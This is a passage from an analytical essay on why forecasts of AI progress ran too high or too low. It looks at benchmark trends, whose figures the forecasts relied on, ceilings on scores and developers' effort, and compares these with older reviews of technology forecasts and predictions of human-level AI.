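Half of those ten short records had no more than one result, so there was no trend to extend. Griffin and Tversky's idea about strength and weight doesn't apply there, because a forecaster who has seen only a single score of 6.9% has no jump to overreact to. It does apply when a second result is far above the first, as happened on MATH in 2022 and on FrontierMath in 2024. In both cases the second score came from a developer. Superforecasters who had seen the MATH jump still gave the 2024 outcome less than a one in ten chance, whereas AI Digest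 respondents who had seen the FrontierMath jump forecast about ten points too high. The errors therefore went in opposite directions after similar trends. The two cases also differed in the forecasters, the year and how far ahead they were forecasting, and one pair isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

The best counterexample to the claim that people extend long trends too little is the forecast of public concern, in which respondents expected a share more than four times that in recent polls. OpenAI's line through fifteen training runs also overshot, but a formula produced that forecast, so it tests whether the trend continued rather than how people judge trends.

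A long record doesn't settle the shape of the curve, either. In February 2026, with six years of data available, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that a plateau was a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, but acknowledged that it had tested its models only on the data used to fit them. METR's time horizon has since risen from about 12 hours to about 40, so the plateau has not arrived yet on that measure.

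### Who supplied the numbers

The prediction that people trust poor sources too much has the weakest laboratory support, but the table supports it more strongly than it supports the prediction about length. Four of the six forecasts that relied on a developer's figures were too high, compared with three of the nine that relied on independent figures. If all the cases were statistically independent, a difference this large between the forecasts that relied on developers' figures and the rest would arise by chance about one time in eight.

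Respondents probably erred because OpenAI's o3 scores gave them starting figures that were too high, not because they were too trusting. Google's MATH score for Minerva was also a developer's claim, but it met the question's rules, and forecasts made after it were too low.

Starting figures that are too low push the error the other way, as may have happened with revenue and Cybench. The direction seems to depend on whether the starting figure is too high or too low under the question's resolution criteria. Whether a company, a tester or a newspaper supplied the figure is only a rough guide to that. Only one case in the table relies on press reports, which is too few to judge news as a source.

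### New measures, ceilings and developers' effort

Eight of the eleven forecasts about new tests were too low, while three of the four about older measures were too high. This is largely because forecasters usually first see a benchmark at the bottom of its S-curve, when scores are about to climb quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that scores rose in a single year by 49 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by 67 on SWE-bench. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who has seen only ordinary data series, which rarely move that fast, will predict too small a rise.

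SWE-bench Verified is the obvious exception, since it was only a few months old and respondents still forecast too much progress. Revenue is an exception in the other direction, with a longer history and forecasts that were too low.

A ceiling on scores should make the direction of error change partway up. If progress follows an S-curve, someone who repeats the last gain in percentage points will forecast too low on the lower half, where gains are still growing, and too high on the upper half, where they shrink. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since it had the highest starting score of the AI Digest benchmarks and its forecast was too high. MMLU doesn't fit, because it stood at 67.5% in mid-2022, well past the middle, and the crowd's forecast for the next year was 14 points too low. Some people ignore ceilings altogether. Epoch AI found forecasts for RE-Bench above the average maximum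 score of its tasks, which is about 1.82.

On scales with no upper limit, exponential growth bias should make forecasts too low. The forecasts of revenue, the time horizon and effective compute fit this pattern. Musk's robotaxi forecast was too high, but he was making a promise about his own company's product rather than extending a curve.

Developers' effort separates the forecasts that were too high from those that were too low more cleanly than any other feature in the table. Forecasts were too high for all three quantities that the major AI developers had little reason to raise: robustness on CIFAR-10, skill at Angry Birds, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem. All twelve forecasts that were too low concerned something that developers were working on. The Metaculus tournament fits this pattern, because its forecasts were too high for paper counts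 and for supercomputers that AI companies mostly don't use. The psychology experiments don't test the effect of effort, because nobody in them was trying to improve the series.

Effort does not guarantee fast progress, though. Companies worked hard on driverless cars, green hydrogen and carbon capture, and the superforecasters expected far too much of the last two. Knowing about the effort can also mislead forecasters, as it did the AI Digest respondents who raised their SWE-bench forecasts because companies were tuning models for the test.

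### Distance ahead and type of forecaster

In the table, forecasts were too low equally often whether they looked up to a year ahead (nine of fifteen) or further (three of five). Errors should still grow with distance, and damping, the assumption that a trend will slow, gives a reason to expect longer-range forecasts to be too low more often. The LEAP panel, for example, followed the trend in METR's time horizon for eight months and then assumed it would nearly stop.

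The long-range rows are a poor test because they include only forecasts that can already be checked. A survey forecast of 2054 can be checked in 2026 only if the event has come early, whereas a forecast of 2019 can be checked whether or not the event happened. The long-range rows therefore include the cautious forecasts that failed and leave out those that may yet prove right.

The Hypermind crowd and the superforecasters were too low on four of five questions. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly follow AI closely, were too low on four questions, too high on three and about right on one. This agrees with Keren's finding that people who have lived with fast growth damp it less in their forecasts. The strongest counterexample is the superforecasters' forecast of carbon capture, which was too high by five doublings.

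The type of question also matters when the same people forecast in the same weeks. The AI Digest respondents' 80% credible intervals were well calibrated on benchmarks, but according to Epoch AI they contained the outcome only 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern. The respondents were overconfident on those two topics and missed in both directions. Epoch AI suspects that they had less good data to extrapolate from.

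The period may matter more than either. Open Philanthropy mentions a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The next month, the Hypermind crowd made its first forecasts on MATH and MMLU, which were far too low.

### Discounting a trend or meeting a break

If a trend existed, the two-part error formula shows whether a miss happened because the forecaster discounted the trend or because the trend broke. The sign of the miss doesn't show this. For MMLU, the table below uses odds corrected for guessing.

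| Forecast | Trend assumed | Forecaster against trend | Trend against outcome | Total error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 | Growth in odds, first score dated mid-2021 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Growth in odds, first score dated to the test's release | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| METR's 50% horizon, 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| METR's 50% horizon, 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
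| Public concern, 2025 | No change from 0.4% | +2.3 | −0.6 | +1.7 |

(The figures are rounded, and the horizon outcome is the 40 hours reported in November.)

Discounting accounts for between half and all of the MMLU miss, depending on the start date chosen. With only two past scores, shifting the date of the first by a few months changes the estimate.

The error in Cotra's forecast of the time horizon counts as a trend break when the forecast is compared with the long record, and as discounting when it is compared with the record since 2024.

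Of the three, only public concern shows people going beyond a trend. The polls showed no sign of growth, so forecasters must have relied on what they thought should happen as AI improved.

GPT-3's overshoot was in the same direction as the one on public concern, but the two had different causes. The public concern forecast extended the trend, so its whole error came from a break in that trend. A study that recorded only the direction of errors would group the two together.

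### What older forecasts add

Researchers have checked forecasts of other technologies against outcomes for decades, with larger samples than any available for AI forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright evaluated the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight judges rated each item on a five-point scale from remarkable success to plain mistake, and he counted an item as accurate if its average rating was "good" or better.

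In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser checked whether they meant this as a probability. They also listed 25 less likely items and gave them roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely. They were far too confident, and since the misses were mostly things that did not happen, their forecasts leaned towards too much progress.

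About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) reaches a similar view of the same book. Projecting the pace of 1966 forward would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) reports that many major studies over fifty years overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000.

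#### Method and distance

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

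The study counted a forecast as a success if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast distance, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years in either direction. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones.

Mullins (2018), one of the same researchers, then repeated the exercise on long-range forecasts alone in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* and found that forecast length had no effect on accuracy. The study collected 769 forecasts from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. Success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty and 36% beyond twenty. The 30% rule is part of the reason these rates are so similar, because a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as correct.

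| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Average timing, for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% | 0.6 years later than forecast |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 1.4 years earlier |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 0.8 years earlier |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 6.3 years earlier |

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The report concludes that every method beats guessing, but it tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and expert opinion scored below 21%.

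The timing column is weaker evidence than it looks that experts expect too little progress, although that conclusion would match the AI researchers who forecast a famous mathematical result for 2054. The column covers only events with a known date, and just 19 of the experts' forecasts had one. Most of the others were for things that had not happened, so they erred in the opposite direction, and the average leaves them out. Nearly all the expert forecasts also came from a single 1964 RAND study, and some of its predictions were for things that already existed. For example, it predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dated from 1942.

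The effect of a forecast's method is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject. One of the three documents that extended numerical trends was a United Nations projection of city populations, which change slowly. Mullins tried to predict accuracy from combinations of up to four features, but no model met the study's strict standard of explaining at least 80% of the variation.

#### Information and physical things

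Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 from 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

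Scoring helps explain why Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 is so much higher than the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found at long range. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed by 2020, so something that arrived in 2005 counted as a complete success. Under the 30% rule it would have failed. Their method cannot detect forecasts that were too slow, and they say they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast. They also removed the writers' caveats before scoring.

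The gap between information and physical things appears in both this sample and Albright's, and AI has a similar gap between test scores and physical things such as laundry, cars and hydrogen. The three samples don't show why the gap exists, but it has the widest support of any feature because it holds across different decades, judges and scoring rules.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasters of human-level AI have no series of past results to work from. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of 95 published predictions made since 1950 to a single date. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the dates had already passed, and the time horizons of those failed predictions were spread much like those of the rest.

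Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had probably mistaken a spreadsheet column about the method behind each prediction for one about who was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. After Armstrong accepted the correction and sorted the data again, 54% of predictions from researchers working specifically on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

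A forecast's date depends on who gives it and on whether they were surveyed or volunteered it. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later, though it called the comparison rough. People who expect little progress don't usually announce it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that voluntary statements lean early by less than a decade, and groups that attract optimists by around two decades.

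According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about the same number of years away, even though AI had improved. Someone extending a trend would have predicted fewer remaining years as time passed. This suggests that most of these forecasters were not extrapolating at all, so their misses, which so far can only be dates that were too early, are little evidence about the errors extrapolation produces.

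### Why the evidence is weak

If the nineteen misses in the table of AI forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too low or too high, a split at least as uneven as twelve to seven would occur more than a third of the time.

The measurements and forecasts aren't independent. Costa audited 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. He calculated the effective number of sources as 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, and got 1.85. For the twenty forecasts, the same formula gives 4.3 as the effective number of collectors, because eight came from the AI Digest survey and four from Hypermind.

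Outcomes in the same year are also connected. If their errors had an illustrative correlation of 0.3, twenty forecasts would give about as much information as three independent ones about how far forecasts run too slow or too fast on average. A hundred would give barely more.

The forecasts for the three outcomes in the table from before 2022 (the training run, Angry Birds and the robotaxis) were all too high. The year therefore predicts the direction of error just as well as developers' effort does, with three out of three in each case, and any tendency for forecasts to be too low may be limited to 2022 to 2026.

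The features also tend to occur together. Ten of the eleven forecasts on capped scales concern new tests that developers were targeting. The eleventh concerns robustness on CIFAR-10, an old measure that developers mostly ignored. No statistical method can separate the effects of novelty, ceilings and effort with a sample like that. Sarma and colleagues write that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration.

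### A study that could separate the features

The two-part split helps with the shortage of outcomes. A forecaster's departure from the trend, log2(F / T), is known on the day of the forecast, so researchers can measure discounting immediately in an experiment. They need to wait for outcomes only to study trend breaks.

The researchers would first draw series at random from two lists, one of published benchmarks and one of prices, chip sales, polls and measures of use. The draw should be designed to include combinations missing from the existing record, such as new tests that developers ignore and old measures that they care about. Before anyone forecasts, the researchers would publish the formula for T, ideally in two versions, one fitted to the whole record and one to the latest year.

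Each respondent would then see one of eight versions of every question, assigned at random. Half would see the last two results and half the last eight. Half would see a developer's own score as the latest figure and half an independent tester's. Both scores would be real, like o3's 24% and 18.7% on FrontierMath. Half the charts would use percentage points and half log-odds. With 421 respondents, as many as the AI Digest survey had, each of the three comparisons would be between two groups of about 210 people. Superforecasters, AI researchers and members of the public should all answer within the same two weeks, so that a new model isn't released after one group has answered and before another has.

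The design would show directly whether short records and developers' claims make people extend a trend further, which no study of past forecasts can.

Learning when trends break would take longer. The same series would need resolving every six months for several years, including at least one slow period. Comparing two kinds of series within one year removes the effect of a surprise only if the surprise affects both equally, and a strong new model raises test scores without moving an opinion poll. Test scores must also stay comparable from one version to the next. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in scale between two versions of a benchmark requires about 23 to 31 systems measured on both, but the comparisons he could find had six and seven.
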